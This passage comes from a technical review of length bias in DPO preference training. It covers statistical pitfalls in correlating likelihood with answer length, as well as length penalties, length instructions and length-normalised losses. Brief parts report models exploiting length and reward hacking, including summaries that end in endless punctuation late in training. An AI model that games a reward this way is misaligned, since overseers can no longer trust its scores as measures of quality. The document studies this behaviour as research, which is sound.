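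Showing that a relationship is absent requires a different test. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025) argues that true effects are hardly ever exactly zero, so the useful question is whether an effect is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a bound $B$, the smallest correlation they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one against correlations of $-B$ or lower and one against correlations of $B$ or higher. The correlation counts as negligible if both tests succeed at the 5% level:

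$$\frac{z_r + z_B}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_r - z_B}{\mathrm{SE}} < -1.645$$

where $z_B$ is the transformed bound. (This is the rule as Shieh gives it; Lakens's article prints the inequalities for correlations the wrong way round.) It amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. That interval is −0.28 to 0.06 for the 7B model and −0.04 to 0.42 for the 35B model.

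Lakens lists 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as benchmarks for small, medium and large correlations. With a bound of 0.3, the 7B result passes the equivalence test (p = 0.03) and the 35B result fails (p = 0.23). Lakens would call the 35B result undetermined, because it is not significantly different from zero or from a correlation large enough to matter. Both results pass with a bound of 0.5 and fail with a bound of 0.1. Nobody set a bound before the experiment, so the 7B result's pass at 0.3 calls for some caution.

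Neither sample could realistically have passed with a bound of 0.1. Shieh shows that a sample with fewer than 279 observations can never pass the version of this test based directly on $r$ at that bound, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. A smaller sample can pass Shieh's improved procedure, but with 97 observations the observed correlation would have to be within about 0.01 of zero.

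Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two specific hypotheses. The 7B result is about 3.2 times as probable if the true correlation is zero as if it is −0.3. The 35B result is about 1.9 times as probable if the true correlation is 0.3 as if it is zero. Both ratios are well below 8, which Halsey cites as a threshold for moderately strong evidence, and the second favours a link.

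The two correlations also have opposite signs, which might suggest random variation around zero or a real difference between the models. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against comparing two effects by looking at their separate significance tests, and recommend testing the difference directly. For two correlations this is

$$z = \frac{0.201 - (-0.115)}{\sqrt{1/94 + 1/46}} \approx 1.75$$

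with a p-value of about 0.08. The data therefore do not establish that the models differ, but they give little support to the assumption that they are alike. If both models did have the same true correlation, the best estimate would be −0.01, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.15. That is the best case for a negligible link, and it depends on an assumption that only narrowly survives the test.

### Checkpoints from the same run

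All of these calculations treat the checkpoints as independent observations, which they are not. The checkpoint at step 1,000 is the checkpoint at step 500 after another 500 updates, so the two are likely to assign similar likelihoods to the chosen responses and produce answers of similar length.

Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate the problem of treating repeated measurements as independent, using the example of a study that measures ten people before and after an intervention. With ten independent observations, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant. If the researchers count all 20 measurements as independent, the threshold falls to 0.44, even though they have still studied only ten people.

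The same mistake can have large effects in model evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, or clusters. The ordinary standard error of the average score is too small if answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together. Miller corrects it by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_k$$

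$d_i$ and $d_k$ are the two questions' scores minus the overall average, and $n$ is the number of questions. If all the scores in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

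Miller's formula is for averages, but correlations have a similar problem when both quantities are clustered. Suppose each run contributes $m$ checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of $\rho_x$ in likelihood and $\rho_y$ in length. If likelihood and length are otherwise unrelated, $n$ checkpoints are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

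independent ones. With 49 checkpoints from 18 runs and both correlations at 0.8, this comes to about 23.

In the worst case, each run counts as only one observation. With 18 independent runs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and only a true correlation of 0.62 or more would be detectable with 80% power. The confidence intervals would widen to [−0.55, 0.37] for the 7B model and [−0.30, 0.61] for the 35B model. If the 7B model had 36 runs, its significance threshold would be about 0.33. The true precision is probably between these figures and those in the table, but calculating it requires knowing which checkpoints came from which run.

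Even 18 separate runs would not be a random sample, because the researchers chose the training settings, with six values for each loss. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from a much larger population of possible questions, which is a reasonable idealisation, but it is harder to treat training settings this way. More extreme values would have spread the likelihoods further apart and could have changed the correlation without any change in how the models behave.

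Measurement noise also matters because it pulls correlations towards zero. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that sampling the same model twice can give results that differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Shi and colleagues generated answers by random sampling, so their measured answer lengths contain some noise. If it made up 20% of the variance in those lengths, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.27. Averaging over 433 prompts should keep this noise fairly small, so it is a lesser concern than clustering.

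### Trends within runs and between them

Pooling runs can hide a trend that appears within each run, as in the earlier two-run example, or even reverse it. In the following invented example, three methods each produce three checkpoints. Each cell gives the mean log-likelihood of chosen responses, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

| Checkpoint | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
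| Early | −1.6, 250 | −1.3, 290 | −1.0, 330 |
| Middle | −1.7, 260 | −1.4, 300 | −1.1, 340 |
| Late | −1.8, 270 | −1.5, 310 | −1.2, 350 |

For every method, answers grow by 10 tokens each time the likelihood falls by 0.1, so the correlation within each method is −1. The correlation across all nine points is +0.84, which would be highly significant under the standard test (p ≈ 0.004). It is positive because the methods with higher likelihoods also produce longer answers.

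This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level, such as individuals, from data about another, such as populations.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used data from the 1930 US census to show that a correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. Across the country's nine geographic divisions, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people was −0.619. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they made up a larger share of the population in divisions where illiteracy was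 low. The group-level correlation also depended on the size of the groups, and was −0.526 across states.

Robinson's equation connecting the levels can be rearranged to give the pooled correlation $r$:

$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\,r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_w$$

In this equation, $r_b$ is the correlation between the groups' averages and $r_w$ is the correlation within groups. The quantities $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. In the invented example, these shares are 90% for likelihood and 94% for length, so the equation gives $0.92 \times 1 + 0.08 \times (-1) = 0.84$.

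A pooled correlation near zero is therefore compatible with strong relationships both within runs and between them. Suppose half the variance in likelihood and half the variance in length lay between the 7B runs. Shi and colleagues' published coefficient of −0.114 could then come from a correlation of −0.6 within runs and +0.37 between them, or from correlations of about −0.11 at both levels. In the first case, answers would lengthen as likelihood fell during training, but runs with higher average likelihood would produce longer answers.

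For the same reason, the positive correlation that Meng and colleagues found within a DPO-trained model does not conflict with the weak correlations across checkpoints.

Pearson's $r$ would also miss a hump like the one in win probability. Shi and colleagues checked for a curve in win probability and found that a quadratic reduced the typical prediction error by about 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model, compared with a straight line. This means the unexplained variance fell by more than 40%. They report no such check for length.

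### A better analysis

Researchers could address most of these problems without training new models. They would need a table with one row per checkpoint, giving its run, training step, chosen likelihood and average answer length.

Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a way to estimate the relationship within runs. Their method fits parallel lines, one for each person (or, in this case, each run), with a common slope but different heights. The coefficient, which takes the sign of the common slope, is

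$$r_{rm} = \pm\sqrt{\frac{SS_{\text{measure}}}{SS_{\text{measure}} + SS_{\text{error}}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{measure}}$ is the variation that the common slope explains and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation left over. Differences between the runs' averages do not affect it.

One of Bakdash and Marusich's examples uses 11 people who each completed four blocks of a visual search task. Treating the 44 blocks as independent gave a correlation of +0.38 between response time and accuracy, which suggests that slower people are more accurate or that taking longer helps. Averaging each person's blocks gave +0.59, which was not significant with only 11 people. Within people the correlation was −0.41, so the sign depended on the level of analysis. Bakdash and Marusich interpret the negative correlation as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it means that people were less accurate when they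 were slower, which is the opposite of that trade-off.

The method keeps much of the statistical power of the full sample. If both sets of checkpoints came from 18 runs, a correlation within runs would be significant at about 0.22 for the 7B model and 0.35 for the 35B model. The method still assumes that the errors around each line are independent, which is doubtful for successive checkpoints. It also estimates one slope for all runs, so opposite trends in different runs could cancel out. Finally, it does not separate a real link between likelihood and length from a correlation that arises because both drift during training. Comparing runs at the same training step would remove that drift, as would a multilevel model that includes the step as a predictor.

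Resampling whole runs gives a more realistic interval for the pooled correlation because it reflects how much the result might change with a different set of runs. The analyst draws 18 runs at random with replacement, keeps all the checkpoints from each, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval, although it would still be rough with only 18 runs. Bakdash and Marusich's software instead resamples observations within each person, which does not reflect how much the result might change with a different set of people.

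More runs would be needed for a precise answer. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) simulated adding observations to a study one at a time and recorded when the correlation came within a chosen distance of the true value and stayed there. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the simulated studies had settled to within 0.2 by 57 observations and to within 0.1 by 238. The 35B model has 49 checkpoints, too few for even the looser standard. The code repository, nicebread's *corEvol*, later documented a bug in how the program defined these distances. With the intended definition, the 0.1 standard requires about 260 observations whatever the true correlation.

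Equivalence tests need similarly large samples. If the true correlation were zero, showing with 80% power that it lies between −0.3 and 0.3 would take about 93 independent runs. Narrowing the range to between −0.2 and 0.2 would take about 212.

Researchers can need far fewer runs if they deliberately change how likelihood enters the loss, because the size of the change then no longer depends on the variation that training settings happen to produce. They can also follow Miller's advice to compare models question by question. If two models' answer lengths vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, this halves the variance that the choice of prompts adds to the estimated difference. More prompts cannot replace repeated training, though, because all the answers from one run share that run's peculiarities.

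## Training experiments that penalise or specify length

Researchers can change the length of a model's answers by adding a length term to the training objective or by stating the desired length in the prompt. Neither method changes how log-likelihoods enter the loss. If answers still get shorter, DPO's use of summed log-likelihoods cannot be the only factor that determines their length.

### A cost for every token

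Park and colleagues were the first to study length exploitation in DPO, and they proposed a length-regularised version, R-DPO. They begin with the RLHF objective but subtract a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each token:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The best solution tilts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with a high value of $r - \alpha|y|$:

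$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the raters' reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as it does in DPO, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

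Park and colleagues print the length term with a minus sign, which contradicts both the derivation and their description of its effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which uses R-DPO as a baseline, reports that the sign had to be reversed.

If the raters' reward is quality plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per token, a penalty of $\alpha$ per token cancels the bonus, and the optimal model maximises quality alone. In practice, researchers don't know the size of the bonus, so they choose the penalty by trial.

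The lengths of the two training responses are constants, so the new term has no gradient of its own. It acts through the weight on each pair, which changes from $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to

$$s = \sigma\big(-\beta\Delta - \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Before the first update, $\Delta$ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight is 0.27 for a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 for a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues call this a per-example learning rate. It leaves the direction of each pair's gradient unchanged but gives the second pair 2.7 times the weight of the first.

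The term also changes the gap in implicit reward at which training settles. If the raters' reward is 1.5 higher for the chosen response, the optimal gap is 0.5 when that response is 100 tokens longer and 2.5 when it is 100 tokens shorter.

### Output length and win rates

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH conversations and the TL;DR summaries with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5, then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts per setting. Ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longer at smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its reference. With the length penalty weight $\alpha$ at 0.01 for HH and 0.05 for TL;DR, answers were only slightly longer than the supervised model's.

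Those two values of $\alpha$ penalise length about equally. If the lengths of the two responses in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, they typically differ by about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR, so the length term is around 0.7 in both. Elsewhere Park and colleagues give values of 0.2 and 0.5 for TL;DR, which are probably misprints for 0.02 and 0.05. At 0.5 the term would be about 7, and length would outweigh almost everything else in the loss.

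In a two-epoch run on HH (an epoch is one pass through the data), most of the lengthening under ordinary DPO came within the first tenth of an epoch, by which point its answers were almost twice as long as the supervised model's. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as judge, also peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. In the penalised run, answers hardly lengthened at first and the win rate improved throughout. That run finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers a little over half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

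This timing matters for the correlations that Shi and colleagues found across checkpoints. They plotted a point every 500 steps, and a tenth of an epoch in their schedule is about 200 steps. If their models lengthened as quickly as Pythia did, most of the growth happened before the first trained checkpoint, so length varied much less across the checkpoints they compared with likelihood.

At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised win rates on HH and slightly lowered them on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Penalised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as unpenalised models with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were up to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. Because these runs also differ in $\beta$, the larger gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone. They do show that a model can learn more from the preferences without writing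 longer answers.

The matched runs also had clearly different KL divergences, so models can move different distances from the reference model and still write equally long answers. This supports the earlier explanation for the weak checkpoint correlations, that the likelihood of chosen responses mostly measures how far a model has moved.

These results come from one model size and two fairly small datasets. With 256 samples, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. In an appendix, Park and colleagues report training Phi-2, a Microsoft model of similar size, on UltraFeedback. Answers averaged 252 tokens after supervised training, 276 after DPO and 269 after R-DPO. The DPO and R-DPO models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (6.48 and 6.50 out of 10). DPO lengthened these answers by only about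 9%, so it does not always double answer length.

### The implicit reward outside the dataset

The most important result for the link with likelihood comes from Park and colleagues, who plotted the implicit reward against length for models trained with $\beta = 0.1$ and several values of $\alpha$. They compared the dataset's responses with the models' own answers. On the dataset's responses, the reward had little or no correlation with length, and a negative one under a strong penalty. On the models' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward, equivalent to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68. The penalised models showed this pattern too.

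Park and colleagues' explanation is that DPO fits the implicit reward only on the responses in the dataset and extrapolates it to all others. A preference for length that is too small to notice among 80-token responses can then become large among responses twice as long. In ordinary RLHF, the language model exploits a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. They argue that DPO has the same weakness even though it never scores new text during training.

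Any measure that uses only chosen responses can miss length exploitation. Shi and colleagues tracked likelihood only on these responses, where the implicit reward may look unbiased. Two checkpoints could give every chosen response the same likelihood and still differ greatly in the probability they give to longer answers. A weak correlation between chosen likelihood and output length is therefore compatible with strong length exploitation.

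The figure of 30–46% needs some caution, though, because the log-ratio tends to rise with length on any model's own answers. Suppose each token's log-ratio has variance $v$ and has nothing to do with the length of the answer. For small changes to the model, its average over the model's own tokens is about $v/2$, and length explains a share of the variance of roughly

$$R^2 \approx \frac{v\,\sigma_n^2}{v\,\sigma_n^2 + 4\bar n}$$

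where $\bar n$ and $\sigma_n$ are again the average and standard deviation of length. If answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and $v$ is 0.04, this comes to 40%. Such a model would be only 3 nats of KL divergence from its reference and would have learned no preference for length at all.

A later replication suggests that the trend may be more than arithmetic. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the same kind of plot for Llama models trained with several methods. The trend appeared with DPO and SimPO, which learn from preference pairs, but not with QRPO (the paper's own method) or REBEL, which learn directly from the reward model's scores. The arithmetic applies to QRPO and REBEL answers too, so its effect must have been small or offset by something in their training.

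The reward model's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and the paper suggests that converting its scores into preference pairs may have reintroduced the bias. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average but showed just as strong a link between length and implicit reward. The strength of this link within a model is therefore again a poor guide to how long its answers are.

### Model size and over-optimisation

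Rafailov and colleagues ran their TL;DR experiments at seven values of $\beta$. Over-optimisation, the eventual fall in win rates as a model moves away from its reference, occurred under all three losses. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the rise and fall well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve, and $R$ here is the win rate. Runs with a weak KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of an epoch. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration.

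A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with and without the penalty, and both versions eventually got worse, the penalised one perhaps more so. The penalised model did better when they adjusted for length, but the ordinary model had the higher win rate at low KL divergences. Length is therefore only one of the things a model can over-optimise.

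When Rafailov and colleagues regressed implicit reward on length, length explained the most variance for the smallest model and for models close to the reference. Under the formula for $R^2$ above, length should explain more as a model moves away from the reference, because $v$ grows. Arithmetic alone therefore cannot explain their results.

They trace the problem to how little a finite set of pairs constrains a model. Their simplest case has three possible responses, with one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that puts nearly all its probability on the third, which nobody rated. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences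 outside the data, whose length the losses do not control.

Penalising length may also have side effects. In an experiment reported in *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions in TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed from its starting level. The paper's explanation is that the training pressure shifted from length to confidence, which reward models also favour. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

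### Repeated rounds of DPO

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers after each round, a reward model labels them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. Long answers, which lay outside the original data, then become training data. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that this makes verbosity much worse, and added the R-DPO length term to control it.

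Training started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used the two best answers to each prompt in an existing dataset, with no length penalty. In each of the next two rounds, the latest model wrote two answers per prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and training applied the length penalty with $\alpha = 0.02$. Each round used the latest model as the reference, so the KL constraint in later rounds did not tie the model to OpenChat-3.5. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with length in characters.

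| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, never penalised | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

Two more rounds without the penalty nearly tripled the length of answers, while two rounds with it left the length unchanged. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a length term works, since the two procedures share the starting model, the reward model and $\beta$. However, from the second penalised round onwards, the training answers also differed, because each model generated its own.

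The penalised model was not better at everything. On Arena-Hard it won 20.7% of comparisons, more than the unpenalised iterative model (18.1%) but less than a model with a single round of DPO (22.1%). Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second, when the penalty began. The penalty might well have caused this fall by discouraging written working, but iterative training itself may be the cause, since Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K score for the unpenalised iterative model.

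The same term worked less well in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which reports that neither R-DPO nor a penalty on the reward model's scores shortened answers by much when added to iterative DPO.

### Length as part of the prompt

A penalty assumes there is one right trade-off between length and quality. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* observes that many prompts leave the desired length open. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for two sentences or several pages. Its method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), puts a length limit in the prompt and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

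LIFT makes two new pairs from each existing pair whose responses differ by at least ten words. Suppose the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 80. One copy of the prompt sets a limit of 130 words, and the labels stay the same. The other sets a limit drawn at random between 80 and 120 words, say 100. The 120-word response now breaks the limit, so the two responses swap labels. If the original chosen response is already the shorter one, both copies keep the original labels.

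The researchers applied this to 3,200 human-ranked pairs and trained on the original and new pairs together. For testing, they limited answers to each AlpacaEval prompt to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically. The last column of the table is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model and training | Over the limit | Average words with a limit | Average words with no limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
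|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 65.8% | 216 | 211 | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, R-DPO (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 178 | 187 | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, LIFT | 7.1% | 151 | 220 | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 58.1% | 202 | 188 | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, LIFT | 6.1% | 153 | 158 | 11.1% | 11.8% |

LIFT roughly doubled or tripled the win rates of ordinary DPO, but the last column shows that almost all of the gain came from meeting the length limit more often. Among answers that met the limit, those from LIFT and ordinary DPO won about equally often, although the models met it on different sets of prompts.

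R-DPO's length penalty reduced the 70B model's average answer length whether or not the prompt set a limit, but it did not teach the model to control length. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, almost all of the DPO model's answers were too long and R-DPO showed a similar trend, whereas LIFT's violation rate stayed below 10%.

By the published counts, the chosen response is the shorter one in about 68% of LIFT's new pairs, so the model might simply have learned to write less. This may partly explain the results for Llama 3 8B, whose answers were also shorter when the prompt set no limit. The 70B model, however, wrote 151 words with a limit and 220 without one, slightly more than after ordinary DPO. The same summed log-ratios that accompany verbosity in ordinary DPO can therefore train a model to be brief on request. The difference is in the data, where the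 same text is the chosen response under one prompt and the rejected response under another.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the preference model itself. They observe that fine-tuned models struggle to follow explicit length instructions even though length strongly influences learned preferences. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward mixes a preference for an answer's content with any preference for its length. Their response-conditioned version, Rc-BT, trains on augmented data to separate the two. It can be used to train a reward model (Rc-RM) or the language model directly (Rc-DPO). They report that both methods reduce length bias and improve adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets.

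## Training experiments that rescale the likelihood by length

A length penalty changes how much each preference pair counts but does not change the sum of log-ratios in the DPO loss. Several groups have instead changed that sum, so that extra tokens no longer add to a response's implicit reward in the same way, and then measured the length of the trained models' answers. These studies come closest to an experiment on the link between length and likelihood, because the data and the starting model stay the same.

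The methods differ in the weight they give to each token's log-ratio. The table applies them to the earlier example of a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, after training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.01 nat without teaching the model anything about quality. Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, and Liu and colleagues proposed LD-DPO.

| Method | Weight of each token's log-ratio | Chosen minus rejected |
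|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Averaged DPO | 1 divided by the response's length | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 |
| SamPO | 1 for 100 randomly drawn tokens of each response, 0 for the rest | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| LD-DPO with α = 0.5 | 1 for the first 100 tokens, 0.5 after that | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

### Averaging over tokens

Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced the sum with an average in both DPO and IPO:

$$h\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

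They derived this loss from the RLHF objective. The derivation swaps the reference model for one that scores a response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, finds the optimal model for that reference, and then undoes the averaging. Solving their result for the trained model gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = |y|\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - c(x)\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $c(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The loss ignores length when it compares two responses, but the model it aims for does not. Among answers whose reward is above the threshold $\beta c(x)$, one that is twice as long gets twice the increase in log-probability for the same reward. Under ordinary DPO the two would get the same increase.

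The experiment used Llama2-7B and the TL;DR summaries. A reward model with about 72% accuracy on held-out preferences ranked the training responses and scored the trained models' summaries. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained each loss for two epochs at the best of five values of $\beta$, and sampled 1,024 summaries every 100 steps. The best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for averaged DPO. Since the dataset's summaries average a little under 40 tokens, a $\beta$ of 3 on the mean is equivalent to about 0.08 per token, so the two losses weighted each token about equally. The comparison therefore avoids the main weakness of the SimPO ablation, in which removing the division by length also made training far more aggressive.

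At first the averaged versions wrote shorter summaries and their rewards rose more slowly. Their rewards then overtook those of the ordinary versions before settling at a similar level, and by the end of the second epoch their summaries had reached a higher peak length. Over the first epoch and a half, they earned a higher reward at a given length. In late training all four versions showed reward hacking, with some summaries ending in endless punctuation, and Grinsztajn and colleagues found this more marked in the averaged versions. (The longest string of punctuation among their printed examples came from ordinary DPO, though.)

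The same change to the loss therefore shortened outputs at one stage of training and lengthened them at another. The formula above may explain the late increase in length. A simpler explanation is that the models had broken down and stopped ending their sentences, in which case the increase would be little evidence of a preference for length.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, tested the averaged DPO loss under the name LN-DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness pairs and tested it on prompts from a different dataset. For each method they searched over learning rates, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$. In the best runs, DPO's answers averaged 119.8 tokens and LN-DPO's averaged about 101, which is 15.9% shorter. Quality was practically the same, with a separate reward model scoring LN-DPO's answer higher in 49.5%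 of head-to-head comparisons and DPO's higher in 49.0%.

The LN-DPO model also stayed closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence 26% lower than DPO's. Part of that drop comes from its shorter answers, because the divergence is summed over tokens, but the divergence per token was still about 12% lower. Park and colleagues found that ordinary DPO writes shorter answers when $\beta$ keeps it closer to the reference model, so some of the shortening may come from the smaller movement rather than the averaging. A fair comparison would need equal divergences, which are hard to arrange. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which includes a length-normalised variant of its own method, warns that setting the coefficients to the same value does not make the KL regularisation equal.

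Ahrabian and colleagues stopped every answer at 256 tokens, so the 15.9% figure would understate the difference if DPO wrote more of the very long answers. The difference shrank when they looked beyond the best runs. Across the top quarter of settings, LN-DPO had more of the longest answers than DPO did, perhaps because many of the DPO runs had learned nothing beyond the supervised model.

Developers still use the averaged loss. *Limite 1B* trained with it, setting $\beta = 5$. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses a similar length normalisation to train models that extract structured records from text. Completions in one dataset range from 35 to 1,140 tokens, and without normalisation the longest would dominate the gradient.

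### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the sum but draws the same number of tokens from each response. If $A_w$ and $A_l$ are random sets of token positions in the chosen and rejected responses, each as large as the shorter response, the loss uses

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}} = \sum_{t\in A_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t\in A_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

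SamPO randomly drops tokens from the longer response until it matches the shorter one in length, then compares the summed log-ratios. Averaged over the random draws, the difference between the sums equals the difference between the two mean log-ratios multiplied by the length of the shorter response. SamPO is therefore close to averaged DPO, but it adds some sampling noise and gives more weight to pairs of long responses.

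Lu and colleagues compared it with DPO in four settings. They also tested a hybrid that combines DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen response. The first two rows below show length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2. The other two show win rates against the supervised starting model on 256 test prompts. Lengths are in tokens.

| Starting model and data | Length: DPO | Length: SamPO | Length: DPO + supervised loss | Win rates, in the same order |
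|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 339 | 308 | 15.0%, 17.6%, 13.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 422 | 375 | 380 | 23.2%, 32.0%, 20.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | 250 | 113 | 41 | 74.5%, 82.8%, 86.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 54 | 70 | 41 | 61.0%, 65.7%, 45.7% |

SamPO's answers were 9%, 11% and 55% shorter than DPO's in the first three settings but 29% longer on TL;DR. According to the theory behind the method, removing the advantage of extra tokens should have shortened the TL;DR outputs too, because chosen summaries in that dataset are longer than rejected ones, by a wider margin relative to their spread than in HH. When Lu and colleagues also updated the reference model during training, SamPO's summaries averaged 50 tokens and DPO's 67, with identical win rates. The direction of the effect on TL;DR therefore depends either on details of the procedure or on chance,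 which can't be ruled out because each figure appears to come from one run.

Lu and colleagues also tried the averaged loss on Tulu2-13B, multiplying it by the average length of the two responses to keep its scale similar to DPO's. The resulting model's answers averaged 283 tokens, much closer to the starting model's 262 than SamPO's were, but its length-controlled win rate was only 14.5%. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging smooths out the variation among tokens. The difference in scale between the two versions could also explain part of the difference in results.

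### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response, $l_p$, and gives the rest of the longer response a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

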